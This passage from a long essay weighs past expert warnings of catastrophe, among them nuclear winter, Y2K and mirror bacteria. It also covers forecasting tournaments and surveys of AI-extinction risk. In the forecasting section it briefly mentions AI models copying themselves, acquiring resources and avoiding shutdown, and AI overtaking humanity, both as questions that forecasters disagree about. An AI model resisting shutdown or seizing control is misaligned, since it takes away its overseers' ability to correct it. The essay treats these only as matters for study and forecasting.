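The warning about nuclear winter is still unresolved. A National Academies report in 2025 found large gaps in knowledge at several stages, including how much material would burn and how high the smoke would rise, and a United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war. A historian listing past warnings in 1990 would have said that research had scaled this one down, but in 2008 might have said that research had largely revived it.

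The nuclear winter warning was about what would follow a nuclear war, so the absence of a nuclear winter so far doesn't show who is right. Years without the triggering event shouldn't count as failures of a conditional warning like this.

### The year 2000 fault

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Some programmers had noticed this decades earlier, but the problem became widely known after the Canadian consultant Peter de Jager described it in the magazine *Computerworld* in 1993. Almost all specialists agreed that the fault existed, since anyone could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward, but they disagreed about how much damage it would do. The economist Edward Yardeni eventually put the chance of a severe worldwide recession at 70%.

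Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on finding and repairing the Year 2000 computer bug. Scattered failures occurred on 1 January 2000, but there was no general breakdown. The United States lost the use of some spy satellites for a few days. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

A US Senate committee subtitled its final report on the Y2K computer bug "Crisis Averted". The economist John Quiggin argued instead that much of the spending had been unnecessary, because countries and small organisations that did little had few serious problems. His comparison is the right sort of evidence, but it has weaknesses. Some of those countries relied less on computers, and many used imported software that its makers had already repaired. Organisations that waited could also learn from others' repairs or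 fix things as they broke.

Testers found faults in important systems, and repairing them prevented some harm. But the predictions of social collapse were wrong, since even places that prepared little avoided anything like it. How much of the spending was needed remains uncertain.

### Which claim to score

Each of these warnings combined a modest claim with a more dramatic one, and the two often had different fates.

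| Warning | Modest claim | What became of it | Dramatic claim | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | Rapid population growth would strain food supplies | Partly averted | Hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s | Scaled down |
| Recombinant DNA | Some altered organisms would need containment | Borne out, for fewer experiments than feared | Ordinary laboratory strains could cause epidemics | Refuted |
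| Nuclear winter | Smoke from a large war would ruin harvests | Still undecided | Humanity might die out | Scaled down, but not settled |
| Year 2000 fault | Important programs would fail without repairs | Averted | Society would break down | Refuted |

None of the dramatic claims has proved correct, and none of the modest ones has been refuted. A critic can therefore call the four cases failures, while a defender can call them sensible warnings that other people exaggerated. People remember these cases because they became famous, so they are no basis for a probability, including the roughly 17% chance that Laplace's rule would give the next dramatic claim after four cases without a success.

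The dramatic claims also had less expert support. Far more specialists thought population growth was a problem than thought famine in the 1970s was unavoidable, and far more expected computer faults than social collapse. An outsider who hears that most experts are worried needs to know which claim most of them accept. Otherwise, the outsider may credit the dramatic claim with support that only the modest one has.

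These warnings aren't independent, either. Ehrlich was the most prominent forecaster of famine and the first author of the article on the biological effects of nuclear winter. If his pessimism influenced both warnings, they are weaker evidence about experts in general than two unrelated warnings would be.

### Harms that people averted

People have prevented some feared disasters by acting on warnings, as defenders of expert concern often point out. But anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning prevented the disaster, so the claim needs evidence.

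The best evidence of whether a precaution prevented harm comes from people who did not take it. Most people were not vaccinated against swine flu, and there was still no epidemic, so the vaccine was not what prevented one. Similarly, no epidemics followed when the rules on recombinant DNA were relaxed, so the stricter rules had not been preventing them. Direct measurement can also help. Instruments had detected damage to the ozone layer before most countries agreed to limit the chemicals responsible, so there is good reason to think that those limits prevented further damage.

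Even without such evidence, we can work out how much difference averted harms could make. Suppose people acted on eight of 20 past warnings, and none of the 20 feared disasters happened.

| Treatment of the eight warnings that people acted on | Successes | Cases | Chance for the next warning under Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them all as false alarms | 0 | 20 | 4.5% |
| Leave them out | 0 | 12 | 7.1% |
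| Assume that two of them averted a disaster | 2 | 20 | 13.6% |
| Assume that all of them did | 8 | 20 | 41% |

Leaving them out probably makes the figure of 7.1% too low. People tend to act on the warnings with the best evidence, so the 12 that remain are probably weaker than average. The highest figure is also hard to defend, because it is correct only if every precaution was needed, and the swine flu programme was not.

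If people ignored the other 12 warnings and no harm followed within the time the experts gave, those warnings still count as failures, because action can't have averted the harm. Averted harm is therefore a good reason to doubt a very low base rate for warnings that led to major action, but not for warnings that nobody heeded.

### Warnings that nobody survives to record

If a warning of human extinction came true, no one would survive to record it, so any surviving record of such warnings must consist entirely of ones that haven't come true. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues similarly that people who estimate the risk of natural disasters from the frequency of past events will systematically underestimate the likelihood of disasters that destroy observers.

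Tegmark and Bostrom, who had raised the same problem in the collider debate, argued that if intelligent observers take at least 4.6 billion years to appear, the Earth's survival for that long can't rule out that a typical region of space is sterilised every thousand years.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning leaves out part of the evidence. The survivors' record may be much the same whether disasters are common or rare, but there are more likely to be survivors if disasters are rare, so survival is evidence of a low risk.

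An example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the chance of a huge volcanic eruption in some long period is either 50% or 5%, and any such eruption has a 90% chance of ending all life. The period passes, life survives, and geologists find no sign of an eruption.

| What happens | If eruptions are common (50%) | If eruptions are rare (5%) | Likelihood ratio for "common" |
|---|---|---|---|
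| Life survives | 55% | 95.5% | 0.58 |
| There was no eruption, given that life survived | 91% | 99.5% | 0.91 |
| Life survives and there was no eruption | 50% | 95% | 0.53 |

Someone who takes survival for granted will use only the middle row and learn almost nothing from the quiet record. Multiplying that row's ratio by the ratio for survival gives 0.53, the same ratio that a Martian who was never in danger would get from seeing no eruption on Earth. Thomas concludes that the two effects cancel, and that the observed frequency is a reliable guide when the record is long enough.

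The disagreement is about whether people may count their own survival as evidence. Thomas compares two studies of a Mediterranean diet. A researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds who follow the diet learns little from their long lives, because some such people would probably exist even if the diet were unhealthy. A researcher who picks ten young people on the diet at random and sees them all reach 100 learns a great deal. Believers in the anthropic shadow think humanity is like the first researcher, since nobody could ever have observed their own extinction. Thomas replies that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could easily have had different evidence.

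Thomas's argument is stronger for a simple record like the one in the table, but even if he is wrong, the effect on the record of expert warnings is limited. Outsiders would learn nothing from the failure of past extinction warnings and should stay at their prior, but those warnings would be no more likely to have been right. Failed warnings about smaller disasters would still count against the experts, because Ehrlich's famine, a flu pandemic and a computer breakdown would all have left plenty of people to record them.

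Near misses and smaller disasters can also reveal a danger that would leave no survivors at its worst. Suppose that for every accident of some type that killed everyone, there would be about 100 that killed at least a thousand people but left survivors. If the deadliest accidents were so frequent that humanity had survived only by luck, history should include many of the lesser ones. A record with none would be strong evidence of safety, even without counting humanity's survival as evidence. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) mentions a possible near miss from a natural disaster. According to one speculative hypothesis, the eruption of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago reduced humanity to around a thousand people.

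The historical record is of little use for hazards that have no smaller version. A strangelet that converted the Earth into strange matter, for example, would not cause a smaller disaster first. Outsiders have to judge such hazards by what is known about the mechanism.

### A sample that would give a usable base rate

A better study would choose warnings by date, before checking how they turned out. Researchers could pick random months between, say, 1950 and 2000 and collect every warning of serious harm in a fixed set of scientific journals, academy reports and legislative hearings. This would include forgotten warnings, such as dull ones that proved right and alarming ones that people stopped discussing.

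One team would record what each warning claimed, how probable its authors thought the harm was, when they expected it, and whether they expected it only if nobody acted. The team would also record how many specialists agreed and disagreed. Where possible, the team should work from copies without names or dates, so that knowing the outcome doesn't influence how they read the claim. This wouldn't work for famous cases, such as warnings about spray cans and the ozone layer, because the team would recognise them.

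A separate team would then assign each warning one of the five fates: borne out, refuted, scaled down, averted or still undecided. To meet Cox's objection, the team should require equally strong evidence to call a hazard real as to call it unreal. It could also give a probability instead of a verdict, such as a 70% chance that the hazard was real. For warnings that people acted on, the team would look for places that didn't act, and report a range if it found none.

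Estimating how often warnings prove right would take a large sample. If 10% of 100 sampled warnings proved right, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 4% to 16%. With 400 warnings, the range would narrow to about 7% to 13%. But if the same share stayed undecided as in the study of 88 cases, about 145 of the 400 would have no verdict, which would add much more uncertainty than sampling error does. If the warnings came from the same few people, the sample would contain even less information.

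Checking past warnings would show what share proved right, but not the likelihood ratio for expert concern, which is how much more often experts worry about real hazards than about harmless things. To estimate that, researchers also need to know how often experts failed to worry about hazards that turned out to be real. They could draw a random sample of chemicals, technologies and practices introduced in a given year, then record what experts thought of each one five years later and what effects were known after thirty.

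Suppose a study followed 1,000 innovations, of which 30 proved seriously harmful, and found that specialists had worried about 20 of the 30 and about 100 of the other 970. Specialists would then have been about 6.5 times as likely to worry about a seriously harmful innovation as about any other, and about 17% of their worries would have been justified. The same data would show whether concern had been more accurate when it was widespread, when it came from several disciplines, or when the hazard was easy to test. Very few of the 1,000 would have threatened millions of lives, so anyone applying the result to a possible global catastrophe would still have to argue that experts judge large hazards about as well as small ones.

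## What forecasting studies show about worried experts

Studying past warnings means waiting decades for outcomes, so forecasting researchers have tried something quicker. They ask worried and unworried people for numerical forecasts of many events, some only a few years away, and then check who was right about the near ones. The largest attempt is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose main results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). Clancy relied on this tournament in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* when he sided with the superforecasters. At that time, nobody could check either group's accuracy on the short-range questions; the first scores came out in 2025.

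### How the tournament worked

The organisers recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on artificial intelligence, nuclear war, biological threats and climate change. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed the institute's research director about the design in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. The organisers then merged expert teams with superforecaster teams. In the last stage, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

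The organisers set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, when many of the shorter-term questions would have answers. They also gave cash prizes to people whose explanations their teammates found most useful. A bonus payable in 2100 would motivate nobody, so for the longest-term questions they paid people to predict what superforecasters and experts would say. Karger's team had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions with short deadlines. People paid to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid to predict the real outcome, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. But this result supports the method only where superforecasters are a good guide to the truth, and whether they are for 2100 is in dispute. The main published figures are participants' own estimates, for which they were not paid.

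| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about 0.004% |

The experts on AI and on nuclear war were specialists in their respective hazards. A catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left, as the blog Astral Codex Ten explains in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023).

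Experts put the probability of extinction by AI or nuclear war seven or eight times as high as superforecasters did. The two groups agreed on natural causes, for which millions of years of evidence supply a base rate. Karger had thought that experts might give higher numbers for every rare event, but this agreement persuaded him otherwise. It also limits what Clancy can infer from the higher estimates that people who feared AI gave for asteroids and volcanoes. General pessimism may explain differences between individual participants, but if it explained the gap between the two groups, they should have disagreed about natural causes too.

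Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Temperament could explain this, but the dangers may also be connected. Someone who expects AI to help people design pathogens has a reason to give high estimates for both. Karger thinks the tournament results can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Four months of argument

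Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The clearest change was in forecasts of extinction caused by AI, where the experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

Even that small change may not be due to persuasion, because experts were much more likely than superforecasters to drop out. A commenter on the institute's announcement gives the dropout rates as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Dropouts can change a median even if nobody changes their mind. If seven experts put a risk at 1, 2, 3, 6, 10, 15 and 20%, the median is 6%, but it falls to 3% if the two most worried leave. Karger calls the uneven dropout a big problem for measuring changes of mind. He is less concerned about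 its effect on the overall figures, since people gave their first forecasts independently and those who stayed hardly changed theirs. He adds that news about AI safety during the tournament might also have reassured the experts.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest why the discussions had so little effect. Ideal reasoners who shared their evidence for four months should have moved closer together, but people who look for evidence that confirms their views might not, especially about distant events, where they run little risk of an embarrassing mistake. As support, the paper reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and that they overestimated how worried other people were.

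The contrast between short-range and long-range forecasts has another possible explanation, which is that some forecasters sincerely expect change to accelerate. Suppose a measure of AI's abilities stands at 100. One forecaster expects it to rise by 10 points a year, and another expects it to rise by 10% a year. After two years they expect 120 and 121. After 78 years, the time from 2022 to 2100, they expect 880 and about 169,000. Karger made a similar point to Rodriguez and Harris, that an exponential curve is very hard to tell from a flat line near its start. People who sincerely believe in accelerating change would therefore be expected to combine ordinary short-range forecasts with extreme long-range ones, as would people who escape correction.

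The arguments may also have been poor. Karger read the discussions as they happened and found some excellent and others childish. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions instead of concentrating on the few that mattered most. In the part of the tournament he saw, he noticed no expert with substantial knowledge of machine learning, the technology behind modern AI. He also recalled that many superforecasters saw recent progress as another round of hype, like those that had ended in disappointment before. If so, their low estimates shared a source of error, and by the effective-number formula 80 superforecasters counted as far fewer than 80 independent judgements.

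The experts were not a random sample of their fields either. More than 500 people applied, some through the organisers' professional networks, and the organisers chose among those willing to spend four months on the project. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report quoted by another commenter. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. We would expect this pattern if the selection argument is right, though some of these experts may have joined the movement because of what they had learned about a hazard.

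### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that experts forecasting within their own fields were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

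Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group had given to four results that later occurred. Three are scores on standard tests for AI systems, and the fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
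|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (understanding long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

All four results depended on how quickly the same kind of AI system improved, so they are closer to one result than to four. A single result of typical strength favours the experts' view of AI progress by slightly less than 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

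Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off here. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. They may have understood AI better, or they may expect a lot from technologies they study, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less so for climate.

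These scores weaken the argument for siding with superforecasters, which assumes that people with a record of accurate forecasts will also be more accurate about the dangers in question, including those decades away. Superforecasters had no overall advantage over the experts on the questions with known answers. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-range risk were also all close to zero, which is evidence against the idea that forecasting skill leads people to low estimates of risk.

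The same correlations don't support the worried side, since accurate forecasters weren't more worried either. The test was also imprecise. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, so individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. If the questions measured skill poorly, the test could have missed a real link between skill and views about risk.

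Being right about AI's progress also does not show that AI will kill people. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability at most kinds of mental work, would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI rose from 0.38% to 1%. This was still a third of the experts' 3%, so a superforecaster who had badly underestimated the technology could correct that mistake and remain much less worried than the experts.

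Skilled forecasters don't all give low figures, either. Astral Codex Ten points out that in the summer of 2022 forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of a similar global catastrophe at 30%, against the superforecasters' 9%. By the following summer the Metaculus figure had risen to 38%. The blog suggests that the site attracts people who already worry about such risks. If so, selection affects forecasters as well as experts, and an outsider can't avoid it just by relying on forecasters instead.

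If AI hasn't caused extinction by 2100, that will be only weak evidence that the superforecasters' estimates were better than the experts'. The superforecasters gave that outcome a 99.62% chance and the experts gave it 97%, a likelihood ratio of 1.03.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute studied a narrower question with a smaller group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in the spring of 2023 with 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 worried participants were all experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project,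 and the typical worried participant spent 31.

Worried and sceptical participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would never recover. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, so those three changes can't be attributed to the sceptics' arguments.

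The organisers doubted that misunderstanding could explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. They also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic by only 1.2 points.

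That small figure follows partly from the rule that people can't expect their own estimates to rise or fall on average. According to Karger, the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, and it would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The rule implies that not getting such a finding could lower their estimate only to about 0.09%. A sceptic can therefore think the test is important and still expect to learn almost nothing from it. If both sides also expect the same answer to a question, neither can expect the answer to bring their estimates closer together.

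The participants disagreed more about the distant future than about 2030. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human mental performance in more than 95% of economically important fields. They disagreed about what would happen later: how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities in everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

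The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being. These outcomes are broader than existential catastrophe, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2100. But they suggest that the sceptics mainly expected danger to come later, and perhaps in other forms.

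These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought about what had happened to large mammals when humans arrived on their continents. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The groups disagreed about the prior and about what counts as evidence, so it is unsurprising that eight weeks of discussion didn't resolve their differences.

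Participants in both groups also said that they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. The institute thinks this is most likely because they would take such a change as a sign of new evidence. But this influence means that the estimates within each group depend on one another, so an outsider shouldn't count either group as 11 separate judgements.

The people in this study were chosen because they disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% doesn't show how far apart experts and forecasters usually are. The two sides would also differ less about what to do than the gap suggests. One sceptic wrote that policy should be the same for a 1% chance of most of humanity dying as for a 25% chance.

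### How much a stated percentage means

All these comparisons assume that people's percentages reflect what they believe. The tournament's organisers found reason to doubt this when they surveyed several hundred members of the public. When asked for percentages, respondents gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the experts' and the superforecasters' figures.

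The organisers then asked the same people again, this time giving them a list of eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities and requesting answers as odds. The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, lower by a factor of 750,000, and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. With 8 billion people alive, the earlier median for extinction from any cause implies 400 million expected deaths and the later one about 530, so almost any estimate of a precaution's value would depend on which answer one used.

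The list of examples changed at the same time as odds were introduced, so the odds may not explain the whole change in answers, although some people have said they do. When the organisers removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability still on it. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything mentioned. People who answer in percentages may do something similar, since the numbers they use in daily life mostly lie between 1 and 99. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of an American regulatory agency, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

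Comparisons can also improve an estimate. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to what he gave as the true figure of 1 in 50,000. The list of unlikely events may have corrected the public's estimates of extinction in the same way, or it may have lowered them without making them more accurate. Rodriguez's answers can be checked against the number of people who die from stings, but there is no similar count for checking estimates of extinction.

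The organisers hadn't tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. One of the institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a much smaller effect would still matter. If a list of examples lowered the experts' 3% by even a factor of 1,000, the result would be 0.003%.

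The public attributed a similar share of the total extinction risk to AI in both formats, two fifths in percentages and half in odds. People's sense of how dangers compare may therefore be much steadier than the numbers they attach to them. If the same is true of experts, the tournament is better evidence that they rank AI above nuclear war as a threat than that the chance of extinction by AI is close to 3%.

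### What researchers say when nobody mentions extinction

Wording matters in surveys of AI researchers too. In early 2024, newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from a survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which half of 2,778 researchers put the probability of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) collected objections from invited researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, declined to take part because some questions required people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.

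About 20,000 people received invitations, and roughly 14% replied. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that the respondents were more junior or keener to have their views heard. Katja Grace, who helped lead the survey, answered that it is worth knowing whether most researchers consider such a risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. Dietterich's objection to such surveys is harder to answer. He doubts that most respondents have analysed the risk carefully, and nobody asks them to defend their figures.

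Cian O'Donovan, Jack Stilgoe and colleagues at University College London used an open question to ask more than 4,000 people who work on AI what one thing about it worried them most. According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse in general (10%), misinformation (9%) and job losses (7%).

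These answers don't fully support the article's title. Respondents could name only one worry, so the 97% who named something else may also have worried about extinction. Only 11% gave the most common answer, malicious use, and few people would conclude that the other 89% are unconcerned about it. The two surveys needn't conflict. Suppose 1,000 researchers all think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 90% chance of flooding the world with false information. If each names the harm they consider most likely, nobody will mention extinction, although the median estimate for it is 5%.

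| What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|
| Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? (Field's survey) | More than three quarters agreed |
| How probable is extinction or a similar loss of power? (AI Impacts' survey) | Half said 5% or more |
| What one thing about AI worries you most? (University College London's survey) | 3% named existential risk |

People could quote the top row as near-consensus or the bottom row as near-indifference. The open answers show that extinction isn't what most AI workers think of first, despite the many headlines about their alarm, but they don't show how probable those workers think it is. The survey that asked for a probability prompted people for a number even if they had never thought about one, and a different list of examples might have changed their answers greatly.

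### What 2030 could settle

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One of the most useful is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have confirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought a no was likely.

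Other questions would separate the groups less. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so we can't use the true number to judge which group understands pandemics better. Questions about spending on computer research, the share of people in work and the size of the software industry could show whether AI is changing the economy as fast as some participants expected. But in the adversarial collaboration, neither side's view of existential catastrophe depended much on AI's near-term economic effects.

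METR's question about models that copy themselves and resist being shut down comes closest to a test that both sides accept. A positive finding would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, though only to 1%. If models became more capable for years without such a finding, the worried group would become less worried. A war between major powers would also change the worried group's estimate, according to Karger, perhaps because the countries involved would rush to build more powerful AI.

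By 2030 the institute will also be able to check whether people who forecast well eight years ahead hold different views about 2100 from people who forecast well only two or three years ahead. A clear link would be better evidence than anything the first 38 answers provided, though it would still mean extrapolating from eight years to 78. These checks may not settle the central disagreement, because an ordinary 2030 would be consistent with expecting AI to overtake humanity in 2045 and with expecting it in 2450.

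## Mirror life: one current warning weighed step by step

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which nobody has made and which may not be possible to make for decades. Forecasting can't yet show whether the scientists are right. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has questions on the subject with a deadline of 2030, but the two it features are about whether funders and governments will restrict the research, not how dangerous the organisms would be. Outsiders have to judge the warning by who gave it and how they came to agree.

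Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and the viruses and predators that limit natural bacteria also depend on those shapes. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argue in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria could escape many of these defences, multiply inside people, animals and plants, and spread like an invasive species.

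They give no probability for this, but they write that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, and that they are deeply concerned about how plausible widespread harm is. They are therefore claiming that the catastrophe is probable enough to matter.

Reversed molecules might also make the bacterium less harmful. The British government's chief scientific adviser and 11 other experts discussed mirror life in January 2025. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) reports that they noted the mismatch could stop a mirror bacterium from invading its host's cells, and that nobody knows how this would balance against its ability to evade the immune system. They thought many of the risks would stay unclear unless mirror life existed. A direct test would therefore require making the organism, and if the fear is justified, an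 escape could be irreversible.

### Who gave the warning

The group included synthetic biologists, immunologists, plant scientists, microbial ecologists, evolutionary biologists and biosecurity specialists. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that the 38 included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and that some had spent years working towards the technology.

Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, halted her own research on mirror cells, according to illuminem's summary of a CNN report. The geneticist George Church had promoted the idea in *Regenesis*, which he wrote with Ed Regis. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, they expected a mirror organism to be self-contained, so it would neither affect other life nor catch its infections. When *Wired* asked Church about mirror germs in 2010, he first replied that they couldn't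 infect people, according to The Roots of Progress. He later signed the warning. Adamala and colleagues write that most of the group were sceptical at first.

### Critics and later reviews

Much of the published disagreement is about what to restrict and when. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, makes mirror-image molecules and did not sign the warning. In *Nature*, Zhu (2025) pointed out that dozens of research groups had studied such molecules over three decades. In a magazine feature, *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, he calls mirror organisms "far beyond the reach of present-day science", and he and others consider a broad moratorium on early research premature. An organism can be decades away and still be dangerous, so this objection is more about when to set rules than whether the hazard is real.

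*Mirror life at the crossroads* reports that participants at two symposia in Japan also favoured continued research within an evidence-based framework, with safety management as an essential part. The campaign site GMWatch reports a different complaint from some scientists and doctors, who called the warning a distraction from current experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

Other critics questioned the mechanism. In a reply to the *Science* article, the chemist Ratmir Derda and colleagues suggested that immune systems might recognise mirror versions of glycans, the sugar chains on the surfaces of cells. If so, bodies would detect mirror bacteria more easily than the warning implies.

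Most official reviews have agreed with the signatories on the central recommendation. The British experts wanted guidelines to prevent anyone from developing replicating mirror organisms, though they thought stopping all mirror research would leave Britain less able to manage the risks. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that creating mirror life "could plausibly result in catastrophic harm" and would bring few foreseeable benefits. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls the risks extraordinarily high and proposes a global forum to agree on red lines. The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who hadn't signed the warning, also conclude in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026) that the potential risks of mirror organisms currently far outweigh the benefits.

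Calls for rules have continued. In July 2026 the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone in the world from creating mirror life, according to the kz24.news article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"). Specialists met at the National University of Singapore that September to discuss mirror life.

### What the signatories stood to lose

Adamala gave up a project and Church gave up a vision he had published, so some of the concern came from people acting against their own interests. One signatory also told Stanford University (2024) that they worried the report would add to public fear of biotechnology. But the sacrifice was limited, because nobody abandoned a nearly finished organism and the signatories asked for no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules. Most of the immunologists and plant scientists had no mirror project to lose, and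 biosecurity specialists might gain funding or attention.

Open Philanthropy funded four of the 38 authors for this work and also gave money to the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which supported the group. A fifth author, David Relman, acknowledged past support for work on the same topic. Relman and two of the four belonged to the core group of six who revised the draft. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* states that the institute and the staff involved received no funding related to the research, although two of the funded authors list the institute among their affiliations.

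GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, reports that public funders in the United States, China and Europe supported early mirror biology, whereas it links the recent campaign about the risks to philanthropies concerned with human extinction and the very long-term future. This is the kind of funding filter that Cremer and Kemp's figures suggested. It may help explain why funders paid for a long study of the danger but not for an equally long rebuttal, though it doesn't explain why Church changed his mind.

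Critics have interests too. A broad moratorium could close down much of Zhu's research, so his lack of alarm is less reassuring than that of a chemist with nothing at stake, though his arguments may still be right.

### How the signatories were chosen, and how they agreed

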